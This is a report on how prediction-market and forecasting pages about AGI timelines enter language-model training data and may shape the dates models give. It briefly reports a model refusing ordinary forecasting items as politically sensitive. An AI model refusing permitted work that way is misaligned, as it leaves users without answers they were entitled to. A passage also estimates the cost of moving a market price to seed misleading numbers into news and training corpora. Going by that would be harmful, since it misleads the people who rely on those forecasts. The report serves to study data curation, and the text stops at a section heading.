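# How prediction market pages in training data may shape what language models expect of AI

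## What forecasting pages are and how they reach a language model

On a forecasting site, many people estimate the chance or timing of future events, such as a candidate winning an election or a machine first passing some test. People trade with real money on Polymarket and Kalshi, and with play money on Manifold. On Metaculus they submit probabilities and earn scores instead of trading. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a popular subject on several of these sites. Their pages give forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, will arrive, and odds on the harm it might do.

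Developers train language models on huge collections of text, much of it from the public web. Forecasting pages are public, so the training text may include a crowd's estimate of when AGI will arrive. A model trained on that estimate may later repeat it, or give an answer closer to it, when a user asks. Whether this happens, and what developers should do about such pages, are open questions.

In this report, a forecasting page is any web page that shows a forecasting question along with its current crowd forecast, rules, comments or links to similar questions. The crowd forecast is a number that comes from either trading or pooling people's stated probabilities.

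### Prices and pooled forecasts

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens, and nothing otherwise. Leaving fees and risk aside, someone who thinks the event has a 70% chance should buy if the price is 60 cents and sell if it is 80. These trades move the price, which the site displays as a probability.

A new market on Polymarket has no price until one trader's offer for Yes and another's offer for No add up to $1. For example, if one offers $0.60 for Yes and the other offers $0.40 for No, each gets a contract. After that, the page shows the midpoint between the highest price a buyer is offering and the lowest price a seller will accept. If those prices are $0.34 and $0.40, the page shows 37%, although nobody can trade at $0.37. If the gap is more than $0.10, the page shows the price of the last trade instead.

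Kalshi routinely displays the price of the last trade. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) describes its market on US inflation for April 2025. Six days before the official figure came out, the last Yes trade on monthly inflation above 0.3% was at 28 cents, while a new buyer had to pay 32 cents for Yes or 72 cents for No. So "28%" was one of several reasonable summaries of that market.

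Across 46,282 Kalshi contracts, Bürgi and colleagues found that events with higher prices happened more often, and that prices grew more accurate as markets neared closing. But low-priced contracts won less often than their prices implied, so a 5% price on Kalshi tends to overstate the chance. People who bought below ten cents lost over 60% of their money. The sample covers only the last ten days of each market, while most AGI questions have years to run. Earlier work on another market, InTrade, found a similar distortion in contracts further from closing, and suggested that traders pay less for a payout they must wait for.

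A price may also differ from traders' average belief. Bürgi and colleagues describe a model by the economist Charles Manski in which traders stake everything on their preferred side, and a price *p* is compatible with any average belief from *p*² to 2*p* − *p*². A price of 0.60 could therefore reflect an average belief between 0.36 and 0.84. Under other assumptions about how people size their bets, the price equals the average belief.

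AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Prediction Markets* reported in January 2024 that Manifold's users could give its play currency, mana, to charity but could not withdraw it as cash. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) cites earlier research in which play-money markets produced probabilities about as well calibrated as real-money ones, meaning that events priced at 70% happened about 70% of the time. The opening price on a Manifold page can mislead, however, because the question's creator sets it and the default is 50%, so a page can show 50% before anyone has traded.

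AI Impacts also notes that a market, whatever currency it uses, can't reward a correct forecast of an outcome that prevents the payout. Some of the people who forecast AGI think it may lead to human extinction, which would prevent any payout.

According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, the site is not a prediction market. It calculates a community forecast by taking the median of each forecaster's latest probability, with more weight on recent ones. In the FAQ's example, three forecasters give 80%, 60% and 20%, so the community forecast is 60%. When the forecaster at 60% withdraws, it drops to 50%, even though the other two forecasts haven't changed. Metaculus hides the community forecast when a question first opens so that the earliest forecasts don't influence later ones.

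### One question from wording to resolution

The Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* grew out of a disagreement between two AI safety researchers. In February 2022, Paul Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold by 2025 at the Olympiad, a six-problem contest for school students. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance. A Manifold user turned this disagreement into a market with a one-line rule that it would resolve (settle officially) as yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded.

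The short rule left many details open, so traders argued in the comments about whether a new model's score on the 2024 problems would count, and whether anyone could trust a model that might have trained on the published solutions. In July 2024 the title changed from "by 2025" to "by the end of 2025". Christiano eventually posted a long list of conditions, including that the system had to be built before the contest and finish each day's problems within 4.5 hours, and that it would get no partial credit.

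Manifold showed a price of 82% in a copy of the page from May 2025 and 45% in a copy from 12 July, as that year's contest was starting. Google and OpenAI then announced models that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, according to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025). The price jumped to 93%, Christiano confirmed the result, and the market resolved yes. A copy from April 2025 is headed "Resolved N/A", apparently because Manifold had voided a parallel version of the question that ran on a second currency, while the play-money version stayed open. If a model's training data included only one of these copies, the model would be trained on a price of 82%, a price of 45% or a notice that the question was void.

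Neighbouring questions spread the numbers further:

- Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved no on 29 July, because the winning systems were not open to the public.
- Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) stood at 15 August 2026 in a copy from August 2025.
- Polymarket's version depended on two named prize bodies, and late Yes trades listed by the data site Struct went through at a tenth of a cent.

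Much of the spread in forecasts about AI and mathematics comes from differences in each question's rules, so someone who saw only the titles and the numbers might wrongly conclude that forecasters disagreed wildly.

Some questions also end without a yes, a no or a value. Administrators at Metaculus resolve a question as Ambiguous when the facts stay unclear, and annul it when the facts are clear but the question is not. Their examples of unclear questions include one about when a fusion reactor would reach "ignition", a word its author had not defined.

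### From web page to model

First, a crawler, which is a program that follows links, saves a copy of each page it finds as the page appears that day. Software then extracts the text and discards the page's code and layout, which can also remove the market price. Developers typically drop pages in the wrong language, very short pages, spam and duplicates. The remaining text forms a web corpus. Curation means choosing what goes into the corpus, in what form and how often.

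Filtering still leaves many duplicates and scraps of junk text. In *What's in My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) searched ten such corpora, including C4, which Google used to train its T5 model, and RedPajama, a public attempt to reproduce the data behind Meta's Llama. About half the documents in RedPajama were duplicates, and bits of page code and stock phrases from comment forms were among the most common strings in several corpora. Elazar and colleagues counted documents as duplicates only when their texts matched exactly, so a forecasting page saved on two days, with one digit changed, would count as two different documents.

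Any single forecasting site is probably a tiny part of a corpus like these, since even the most common source in C4 supplied less than 0.05% of its pages. But it could still have a larger effect on a narrow question, such as the date of some AI milestone, because the forecasting page and the articles that quote it may be much of the text about it. Outsiders mostly can't check this for the leading commercial models. Elazar and colleagues note that the developers of GPT-4 and PaLM-2 disclosed little about the sources or contents of their data.

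Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to whatever piece of text comes next in the corpus. If the page has "45% chance" under a question about the Olympiad, the adjustment makes "45" a little more likely after similar words. The effect of one page should be faint, but it should be stronger if the corpus contains many copies of the page or many news stories quoting the same figure. The procedure has no built-in way to mark a forecast as out of date.

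Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant, mostly by training it on example answers and ratings of its own answers. This can change how the model answers questions about AGI without using any forecasting pages, for instance by teaching it to give a range or decline to answer. Many assistants can also search the web while answering and may find a market's current price there, so anyone studying the effect of training has to turn search off.

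A model's knowledge cutoff is the approximate date after which its training data contains little or nothing. The 15 models that Douven tested had cutoffs from March 2023 to August 2025. He compared each model with the cutoff price, which is the crowd forecast at that model's cutoff. Official cutoff dates can be inexact. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that November. It answered that it knew of none, but it gave the right date when its instructions were changed to put its cutoff in November. They acknowledge that this may have been a lucky guess, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October, but they still advise a buffer of a few months. The training data may also contain snapshots from years before the cutoff.

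### What counts as a model's belief

An elicited forecast is the probability or date a model gives when asked. For these tests, it counts as a belief if it stays stable when the question is reworded. This definition implies nothing about the model's inner states.

Douven's procedure is typical. He gave each model a statement and a date, told it to rely on its training knowledge, and asked for a number between 0 and 1. One Gemini model at first returned no usable number on 88% of the items, and a small Llama model refused 22.6% of them as politically sensitive until Douven added a line describing the task as an academic exercise. Stability belongs in the definition because a model's answer depends partly on how the question is asked. Suppose a model gives 40% for AGI by 2030 and, in a separate conversation, 40% for no AGI by 2030. Those probabilities should add up to 100%, so there is no belief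 to explain. Paleka and colleagues remark that current models "are not very consistent".

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For one question it is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Researchers average this over many questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. If the true chance is 80%, a forecast of 0.8 will average 0.16 and a forecast of 1.0 will average 0.20.

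Scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. Paleka and colleagues point out that someone who always gives the true base rate *b* will average *b*(1 − *b*). That is 0.25 on coin-flip questions and 0.0475 on events with a 5% chance, even though the forecaster shows no skill at telling one question from another. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), a test of models on 3,000 settled Polymarket questions, therefore compares each score with that of a base-rate forecast. Scoring also requires a known outcome, so nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI in 2040.

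### Copying, anchoring and deference

Forecasting pages could affect a model's answers in at least three ways. In July 2025, the Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median answer of 2 May 2027, from 1,663 forecasters. The other dates below are invented.

- **Copying** is giving a remembered or retrieved crowd forecast as one's own. Asked when such a system will arrive, the model answers "May 2027" because that date stood on a page in its training data or search results.
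- **Anchoring** is being pulled towards a number whether or not its source deserves weight. A model that would otherwise answer 2032 answers 2029 once the prompt mentions 2027, and it moves just as far when the prompt attributes 2027 to a random number generator.
- **Deference** is giving weight to a forecast because its source is taken to be reliable. The model moves from 2032 to 2028 when the prompt credits 2027 to Metaculus, and hardly at all when the prompt credits the same date to an anonymous commenter.

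Copying, anchoring and deference call for different responses from a developer. A developer worried about copied, out-of-date numbers can remove the pages or label them with dates. Anchoring is a fault regardless of where the number came from. A developer may want some deference, since pooled forecasts often have good track records, though a good record on elections is weak evidence of accuracy about AGI. A single shifted answer can't show which of these caused the shift, so a test has to vary the number and its source separately.

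As of December 2026, no published study appears to isolate the effect of forecasting pages on what models predict about AI, so any claim that these pages have moved a model's AGI date is an inference. Paleka and colleagues show that models have the opportunity to copy from such pages, but did not measure how often they do. For example, a Manifold question about an AI winning Olympiad bronze had been collecting bets and written reasoning since May 2023. Douven compared the accuracy of models with that of cutoff prices, but did not trace where the models' numbers came from. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* tested what models produce from the question alone, without changing what they had trained on.

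## Finding forecasting pages in a corpus and checking what text survives

The simplest way to find forecasting pages in a corpus is to search by web address. Many corpora keep the address of each document, so a program can count the documents and tokens (the words and word fragments that a model trains on) from each site. Searching for phrases that forecasting sites repeat will catch pages stored under unexpected addresses. The hardest copies to find are in news stories, newsletters, forum posts and uploaded datasets, which may quote only a sentence.

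### Counting documents and tokens

Elazar and colleagues released free tools for counting and searching text in a corpus. The counting tool goes through the whole corpus and keeps an exact tally for each site. An exact tally of whole documents would take too much memory (over 800 gigabytes for C4), so the tool stores a short code computed from each document instead. Two different documents occasionally get the same code, and the tool then counts them as the same document.

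Counting pages by site requires a corpus that includes their web addresses, and only five of the ten corpora that Elazar and colleagues studied do. The Pile, which was used to train several open models, does not include them, so anyone studying it has to start by searching for phrases.

Document and token counts are both useful because they can rank sites differently. In C4, the *New York Times* supplied the most documents, but Google's patent site supplied the most tokens. On a forecasting site, a question with 650 comments and a question with none each count as one document.

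The *Washington Post* built a public lookup for C4 that gives any site's rank and token count. The programmer Simon Willison reported in *Inside the secret list of websites that make AI chatbots sound smart* that his site ranked 106,649th, with 189,767 tokens. That is about 0.0001% of the corpus, or roughly 450 documents of average length.

There seems to be no published count for Metaculus in C4, and one would be of little use for studying AGI forecasts. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) dates the crawl behind C4 to April 2019. Metaculus opened its questions on weakly general and general AI in January and August 2020, and Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold all launched after the crawl, so C4 can't contain any of these forecasts.

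RefinedWeb, which covers crawls up to February 2023, and Dolma, which covers May 2020 to June 2023, could contain forecasting pages. There seem to be no published counts of forecasting sites in either corpus, so a developer would have to count them.

### Searching for repeated phrases

Elazar and colleagues' search tool uses an index of the corpus to count and retrieve documents that contain a phrase, and it can combine conditions. Searching for "Total Forecasters" together with "Community Prediction" should find Metaculus pages with few false hits, while "This market resolves to YES if" should find many Manifold pages, plus some blog posts that quote them.

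The search phrases have to cover several versions of each site's design. Copies of Metaculus pages from December 2024 to July 2025 have the label "Community Prediction" above the number. An October 2025 copy of Metaculus' page on weakly general AI has the label "Current estimate" instead, so a search for the older wording would miss it.

Phrase searches are most useful for finding copies at unexpected addresses. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, itself a copy of a Metaculus question, appears at three addresses on the hosting service Vercel. None of these addresses contains the word "Manifold", and a count of pages on Manifold's own domain would miss all three copies. Two of the copies give an expected year of 2036.04, but in one of them unrelated letters have replaced the symbol for Manifold's currency. The third gives 2036.38.

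### Finding quotations on other sites

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, developed a method for news that would also work on a corpus. They collected 6,990 English-language articles from 2024 and 2025 that mention prediction-market sites, then used a pattern search to flag 1,826 sentences that paired a site or "the market" with a probability. A language model labelled these sentences and people checked the labels, which left 1,582 sentences that quoted market odds.

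Ibrahim and Zaki matched 918 of those sentences to a specific market, 905 on Polymarket and 13 on Kalshi. They couldn't match the other 664, or 42% of the total, to any one question. Someone who found one of these unmatched sentences in a corpus would have a probability but not the question's exact wording or rules.

Two people also coded a sample of 303 sentences the model had accepted, without seeing its labels, and judged that about 98% did quote odds. Because the sample included no rejected sentences, it can't show how many the model missed. A developer searching a corpus would face the same problem, and could estimate the misses by planting known examples or reading a random sample of unflagged text.

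Ibrahim and Zaki mainly studied which prices become news. They identified 44,976 price moves of at least five percentage points that came with heavy one-sided trading. In the three days after such a move, articles quoted the market's odds about a third more often than in the same market's ordinary weeks. The same event could have moved the price and prompted the coverage, so this is not evidence that price moves cause citations.

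A market's earlier trading volume was a much better predictor of press citation than the size of the price move. The press quoted the odds within a week after 0.55% of moves in the least prominent fifth of markets and 6.93% in the most prominent fifth. News text in a corpus will therefore heavily over-represent a few well-known markets. In technology, the category closest to AI, the link between price moves and citations was positive in 2024 and negative in 2025. Ibrahim and Zaki suggest that reporters cover product launches directly and have little need for the odds. This gives some reason to expect that the news rarely quotes AI markets, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

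A news story also keeps the price it quoted, even if the market moves back the next day. Someone could therefore push a price to get a misleading number into the news, and from there into training data. Ibrahim and Zaki divided the money that usually accompanies a five-point move by the chance of a citation, and got $0.7 million to $1.0 million at every level of market prominence. Obscure markets are cheap to move, but journalists rarely quote them.

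However, a forecasting page can enter a corpus without a journalist's involvement. In technology markets where trading measurably affected the price, a five-point move typically came with about $8,000 of trading. If someone moved a price by that much, the new price would enter the corpus only if a crawler visited the page before other traders moved it back.

Several other kinds of site also hold copies:

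- Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI, stores the text of whole Metaculus pages.
- A podcast service that reads forum posts aloud also publishes their text. One of them, aphyer (2024), in *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful*, quotes Polymarket's rules for a market on Venezuela's presidential election.
- A second website hosts a copy of the newsletter *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024), which covers prediction markets.
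- A blog reposted the title of Metaculus' question on weakly general AI with a description of the site but no forecast.
- Dataset and code-hosting sites hold bulk exports of Manifold and Metaculus questions. In one, each row gives the price as a decimal and the dates as 13-digit numbers.

### What extraction keeps and loses

Forecasting sites build much of each page with scripts that run in the reader's browser. If a crawler saves the page before the scripts finish, some of the text will be missing. In an archived Metaculus profile page, variable names in double curly brackets appear where the headings should be. The numbers on the page are still there, including the user's 1,215 predictions on 558 questions.

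Question pages have subtler gaps. A December 2024 copy of Metaculus' page on weakly general AI gives a median forecast of 11 December 2026 from 1,554 forecasters. The labels "Opened", "Closes" and "Scheduled resolution" have nothing after them, and all that remains of the comment section is "? comments". A July 2025 copy includes the question's opening date of January 2020 and closing date of January 2200. But neither copy gives the date of the forecast, and the question's own dates only place it within a 180-year span.

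In a copy of Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, all the dates are missing, and the labels from a chart have run together into a string from 0% to 100%. The forecast of 1%, from 70 people, appears just above that string, next to a mean of 13.2%. Software that looked for a percentage on the page would find 13 of them. In Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, the question on US restrictions on generative AI gives two different counts of participants, with "19 forecasters" at the top and "Total Forecasters 13" further down.

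A missing date matters a great deal for AGI forecasts, because they move. These are four copies of one Metaculus question, on when the first general AI system will arrive:

| Date of copy | Forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 4 April 2030 | 1,499 |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | 1,800 |
| 20 March 2026 | August 2032 | not clear |
| 10 November 2026 or later | 15 April 2030 | 1,900 |

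The February 2025 row comes from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), and Longterm Wiki stored the two copies from March 2026. The predicted date moved more than two years later, then returned close to where it started. Without dates, the February 2025 and November 2026 copies would suggest that forecasters had barely changed their minds.

The stored date of a copy can also be wrong. A search index dates the newest copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* to August 2025, but the copy lists a blog post from 10 November 2026, so it can't be older than that. Comparing the stored date with the latest date in the text is an easy way to catch such errors. The number of forecasters also helps put copies in order, since it usually only grows.

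Manifold pages can keep more of their text. Manifold's *2025 SOTA LLM releases cause Kokotajlo to increase AGI timeline estimate?* (2025) is a market on whether that year's new language models would lead Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, to expect AGI later than before. The copy has a price of 90%, the full rules and a long discussion. Its closing date is "Dec 31" with no year. The comments are undated and partly in reverse order, with one about a model from November 2025 appearing before comments from April.

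Without the rules, a reader who saw only the title and "90% chance" could easily take the page as a forecast that AGI was getting closer. In the comments, one trader asks whether "increase" means a longer timeline or a faster one, and the question's creator answers that it means slower progress.

### Sorting the text by type

One forecasting page can contain a price, rules, background, comments and links to other questions, so it makes sense to label passages as well as whole pages. A price is useful only with its question and date. The rules remain useful after the price is out of date because they define what the question meant.

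The background section of a forecasting question can contain other people's forecasts. A copy of Metaculus' question on weakly general AI, stored on an unrelated site under the name "Our World in Data", includes an old survey in which half of AI researchers gave a 50% chance of "high level machine intelligence" by 2040. A fifth thought the chance wouldn't reach 50% until 2100 or later. A search for crowd forecasts would miss these numbers, even though a model would train on them.

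Comments range from careful argument to jokes. Metaculus lets users list and vote on "key factors" that could hasten or delay an event. In the October 2025 copy of the page on weakly general AI, the factor "AI become student of arts university in Vienna" has 22 votes, while a factor about reliable AI agents has one. In the newest copy of the general AI page, the word "Hastens" follows the factor about AI companies failing to get funding. The label looks backwards, and it's unclear from the text alone whether users chose it or extraction misplaced it.

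Lists of similar questions contain many forecasts in little text. One list that Longterm Wiki stored includes a 35% chance of universal basic income five years after AGI, a forecast that the human population will be 8.79 billion at that point, and a date for AGI. Each entry gives the number of forecasters, then the question's title, then the forecast, so software that splits the list in the wrong place will attach numbers to the wrong questions.

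Some markets are about other forecasting questions. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* stood at 76%, meaning a 76% chance that the market's creator will find Metaculus' definition of AGI too easy to satisfy. The page also quotes a Metaculus range of 2026 to 2047 "at the time of writing", but doesn't say when it was written. A filter that looked for "AGI" near a percentage would probably record the 76% as an AGI forecast.

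Void questions need their own label because nobody can check their last price against an outcome. Under Metaculus' competition rules, annulled and ambiguous questions stop counting towards scores. Prices on Manifold may have been unreliable even before a question became void. In Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, one user describes traders who notice an ambiguity, say nothing, and bet on the side with the higher payout, planning to demand a void result if the creator rules against them.

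Abandoned questions are harder to spot because they look like open ones. Manifold users traded on whether the site would have a good search function by the end of April 2023. The question resolved no in October, more than five months after trading closed, and someone had tagged it "please-resolve" in the meantime. A crawler that visited in those months would have saved an unresolved question about a date that had already passed.

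Practice questions can look just like real ones. In its *Official Competition Rules for the Bridgewater Open Forecasting Tournament* (2025), Metaculus announced a month of practice questions before the start of official scoring in January 2026. Other questions are personal or playful. One Manifold user asked whether they would still be on a leaderboard for the card game Magic: The Gathering, and the archived Metaculus profile lists a question, with 331 forecasts, on whether a Tau variant of COVID would appear by Tau Day. Douven excluded some Manifold questions as unusable when comparing models with crowd forecasts.

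Ambiguous rules are probably a bigger problem than jokes, though the only figure for how common they are is a guess. In a 1 August 2024 comment on aphyer's post, Jacob Pfau, an AI safety researcher and PhD student, estimated that 66% of Manifold's AI questions and 33% of Metaculus's were ambiguous enough to shift his own probability by more than 10%. He thought fewer than 5% of all Polymarket's markets were contentious.

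Pfau called these numbers guesses and didn't describe a sample. He had created many Manifold markets, and he wrote that two of the three he had invested most in depended heavily on details that the rules left out. As a general example, he wrote that questions about AI test scores often leave unclear whether the model may search the web, or answer many times and submit its most common answer. A developer could replace his guess by drawing a random sample of AI questions and having two people separately judge how each would resolve in a few awkward cases.

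Even a small share of ambiguous questions matters to people who use the prices. In the comments on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is still harmful*, one writer compares a 5% rate of ambiguity to a security that has a 95% chance of tracking Google's stock and a 5% chance of tracking the number of hairs on its chief executive's head. In an ambiguous market, the price combines the chance of the event with the chance that the creator will rule a certain way. Comments asking for clarification are a useful sign of ambiguity, and a corpus that keeps the price but drops the comments loses that sign.

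### How crawler rules change what enters a corpus

Sites can ask crawlers to stay away, mainly through robots.txt, a public file that lists which pages each crawler may visit. The file isn't legally enforceable, but major search engines follow it, and so does Common Crawl, the non-profit whose archive underlies C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma.

Longpre and colleagues used archived pages to track the rules of about 14,000 sites from 2016 to April 2024. In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens in those three corpora came from sites that completely barred at least one of the AI developers or web archives in the study. By April 2024, the share had risen to 5–7%. Among the largest sites, it rose from under 3% to 20–33% in a year, and among large news sites, from 3% to nearly 45%.

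Websites also set different rules for different crawlers. Among C4's largest sites, those that barred OpenAI held 25.9% of the tokens, compared with 13.3% for Common Crawl and 4.1% for Meta. Two developers who crawled the web in the same month and obeyed every robots.txt would therefore have collected different pages. News sites have restricted crawlers faster than most sites, so newer corpora may contain fewer news quotations of market odds, unless developers license the articles. Older corpora still contain pages collected before the rules changed.

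Terms of use are often stricter than robots.txt. Longpre and colleagues found that 45% of C4's tokens came from sites whose terms restricted crawling, but that most crawlers ignore such terms. The rules of a Metaculus tournament, last changed on 5 December 2025, forbid participants to crawl or scrape any page or to copy a significant portion of the content. These rules apply to people who entered that tournament and don't determine what Metaculus' robots.txt allows. Anyone auditing a corpus should check each forecasting site's robots.txt, both the current version and the one in place on the date of the crawl.

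Newer versions of robots.txt can set different rules for search and AI training. In 2026, the file on the software company Panic's help site allowed search, disallowed AI training and barred Common Crawl's crawler by name. If a forecasting site did the same and crawlers obeyed, its pages would drop out of new training data, but assistants could still find its latest prices through search. The rules would cover only the site's own pages, so they wouldn't stop a crawler from collecting Longterm Wiki's stored copies or a news story that quotes the odds.

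## Judging what the pages say about AGI dates and AI risk

The best-known crowd dates for AGI come from two Metaculus questions with very different tests. One is about when a single "weakly general" AI system, not separate programs joined together, will meet four requirements. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), a blog post on forecasting sites, lists them: pass a Turing test (hold a conversation well enough to be taken for human), score at least 600 on the maths part of the SAT, do well on a set of language puzzles, and play the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

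The other question is about "general" AI. According to the rules stored in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it. It must also assemble a scale model of a Ferrari with robotic equipment, average 90% on a set of questions from many fields, and meet a programming condition.

### How the crowd's dates have moved

Metaculus' median dates for both questions have moved by decades. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, a news story from 2023, gives most of the early figures. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers-advice organisation, adds that in 2020 the median for general AI was 50 years away. Most later figures come from stored copies of the Metaculus pages. The last comes from the site itself, which showed 15 April 2030 in early December 2026.

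| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2050 | about 2070 |
| February 2021 | 2036 | – |
| 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 |
| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| Winter 2024–25 | December 2026 | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | April 2028 | September 2032 |
| December 2026 | – | April 2030 |

The largest jump came between 2022 and 2023, when the forecast date for general AI moved about 26 years earlier. According to The Decoder, advances in language models were probably the reason. Since then, the forecast date for weakly general AI has mostly moved later. It was about two and a half years away in mid-2023 and still about two years away in March 2026.

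Each forecast also spans a wide range of dates, though news stories tend to quote only the median. At the end of October 2025, the middle half of the Metaculus forecast for general AI ran from October 2028 to June 2045. That range is almost 17 years wide, so a three-year move in the median is small by comparison.

FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, found that the Metaculus community moved its AGI date later between 2025 and 2026, and so did Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would likely arrive in 2027. Metaculus' page on general AI now lists that post among the factors that could hasten AGI. The Metaculus community may be following these people, or everyone may be reacting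 to the same news. Either way, a page with the Metaculus date and a page with Lifland's date aren't independent evidence.

A web corpus can contain all of these dates, often without the definition of AGI used or the day the forecast was made. The Decoder put "human-like AI by 2026" in its headline, although that date was for the weaker test. Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023) reposted the headline and the opening paragraphs, so the date appears at a second web address. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* quotes a Metaculus date of 18 October 2025. On that day, Metaculus was forecasting a date about two years later.

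Summaries go out of date too. A caption in 80,000 Hours' review says that the Metaculus estimate fell "from 50 years to five years". The text below it gives a February 2026 forecast of a 50% chance by 2033, seven years away, and the summary table still has a figure from January 2025. Longterm Wiki quotes the caption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), also reports a fall from 50 years to five. Language models drafted most of that review, and people checked and revised it. By December 2026, the crowd's date was less than three and a half years away.

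Longterm Wiki also has a table of "Metaculus Median" dates by year, and a model trained on it would learn a false history of the consensus. The table includes a figure for 2018, two years before either question opened. For 2023 it gives 2040, but The Decoder reported October 2031. For 2026 it gives November 2027, which looks like a date for weakly general AI added to a series about the stronger kind.

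### Why AGI questions are harder to trust

An ordinary forecasting question, such as who will win an election, settles on a known date under rules most people understand, but the Metaculus question on general AI is scheduled to stay open until December 2199. Forecasters may wait years to learn whether they were right, and until then they get little of the feedback that improves forecasts on shorter questions.

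The definition also fits poorly with what most readers mean by AGI. 80,000 Hours argues that it is both too strict and too loose. Robotics lags behind other abilities, so the model-car test could delay a yes resolution until long after AI can do most office work. But the rules don't require a system to carry out long projects or make discoveries, so a system could pass every test and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The wording is also ambiguous, which adds noise to the forecasts.

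Some markets have too few traders to keep their forecasts current. This may be true of Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question on general AI, which only 23 people had traded on. Its mean forecast stayed at 2036 from April 2025 to April 2026, while Metaculus' date moved by years. The two dates are also different statistics, since Manifold shows the mean and Metaculus shows the median. A small chance of a very late arrival pulls the mean later, so Manifold would probably show a later date even if both sites' users had the same beliefs.

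Real-money sites have more traders but few useful questions about AI. In the magazine Asterisk (2026), a former chief technology officer of Metaculus analyzed Kalshi and Polymarket. He now runs FutureSearch, so he has a commercial interest in alternatives to markets. He counted dozens of AI markets with $25 million in total trading, compared with $3.8 billion on markets about risks such as wars and bank failures. Many of the AI markets are bets on which company will have the top model on a certain date, which provide no estimate of when AGI will arrive. Kalshi's weekly ones are settled by a public vote between models.

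He also describes how prices can be wrong when few people trade. In 2021, Kalshi ran weekly markets on COVID-19 that averaged $8,000 of trading each. One gave a 3% chance that German cases would pass 35,000 in the last week of December. The Omicron variant arrived a week later, and the market resolved yes. Practical obstacles can also stop traders from correcting a wrong price. In February 2021, Polymarket had a 6% chance that Donald Trump would be president again by the end of March. Astral Codex Ten's author tried to bet against it, but two days later his money still hadn't reached the site.

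Finally, forecasters choose whether to take part. 80,000 Hours suspects that people who answer Metaculus' AI questions are unusually interested in AI. That could make them better informed, or people who expect AGI soon could be more likely to answer. Having 1,900 forecasters doesn't show which is true, because people drawn from the same circles may share the same mistakes.

### Extinction and the payout problem

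A market on human extinction can't reveal what its traders believe, however many there are. A Yes contract pays $1 only if everyone is dead, when no one can spend it, while a No contract pays $1 in every future where someone is alive. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 30% and someone who puts it at 0.1% should therefore both be willing to sell Yes at almost any price, as long as it covers the cost of tying up their money.

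Markets on AGI dates have a milder form of the same problem. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI arrives by 2035, and a 50% chance that it would then kill everyone before the market paid out. By the trader's estimate, Yes pays in 25% of cases, No pays in 50%, and neither pays in 25%. If the trader ignores the cases where neither pays, Yes wins one time in three, so a Yes share that pays $1 is worth 33 cents to them, even though they consider the event 50% likely. In general, if *p* is the chance of AGI by the deadline and *d* is the chance that AGI, if it arrives, prevents the payout, the trader's fair price is *p*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *pd*).

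We don't know how many traders reason this way. AI Impacts concludes only that prediction markets "may not work as well" for AI timelines as for other questions. But if the effect is real, it lowers prices for early AGI, and it is strongest among the traders who worry most.

Metaculus doesn't pay for correct forecasts, but someone who cares only about their score still has an incentive to give extinction a very low probability, because the forecast can be scored only if humans survive. Some people evidently answer sincerely anyway. On the question of whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI, the median is 1% and the mean is 13.2%, which implies that a minority gave much higher probabilities than the rest.

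Metaculus is also inconsistent across its questions about human extinction, according to Pfau. He noted that some of the individual forecasts behind its 1% forecast for human extinction by 2100 dated from 2018. He thought that Metaculus as a whole gives higher odds of catastrophe than superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments.

Surveys avoid the payout problem because respondents don't expect to be paid for being right, but they also lose nothing by answering carelessly. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of advanced AI leading to human extinction "or similar". That wording covers more outcomes than extinction, and the Metaculus question has its own deadline, so the gap between 5% and 1% isn't a clean measure of disagreement.

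### Calibration on shorter questions

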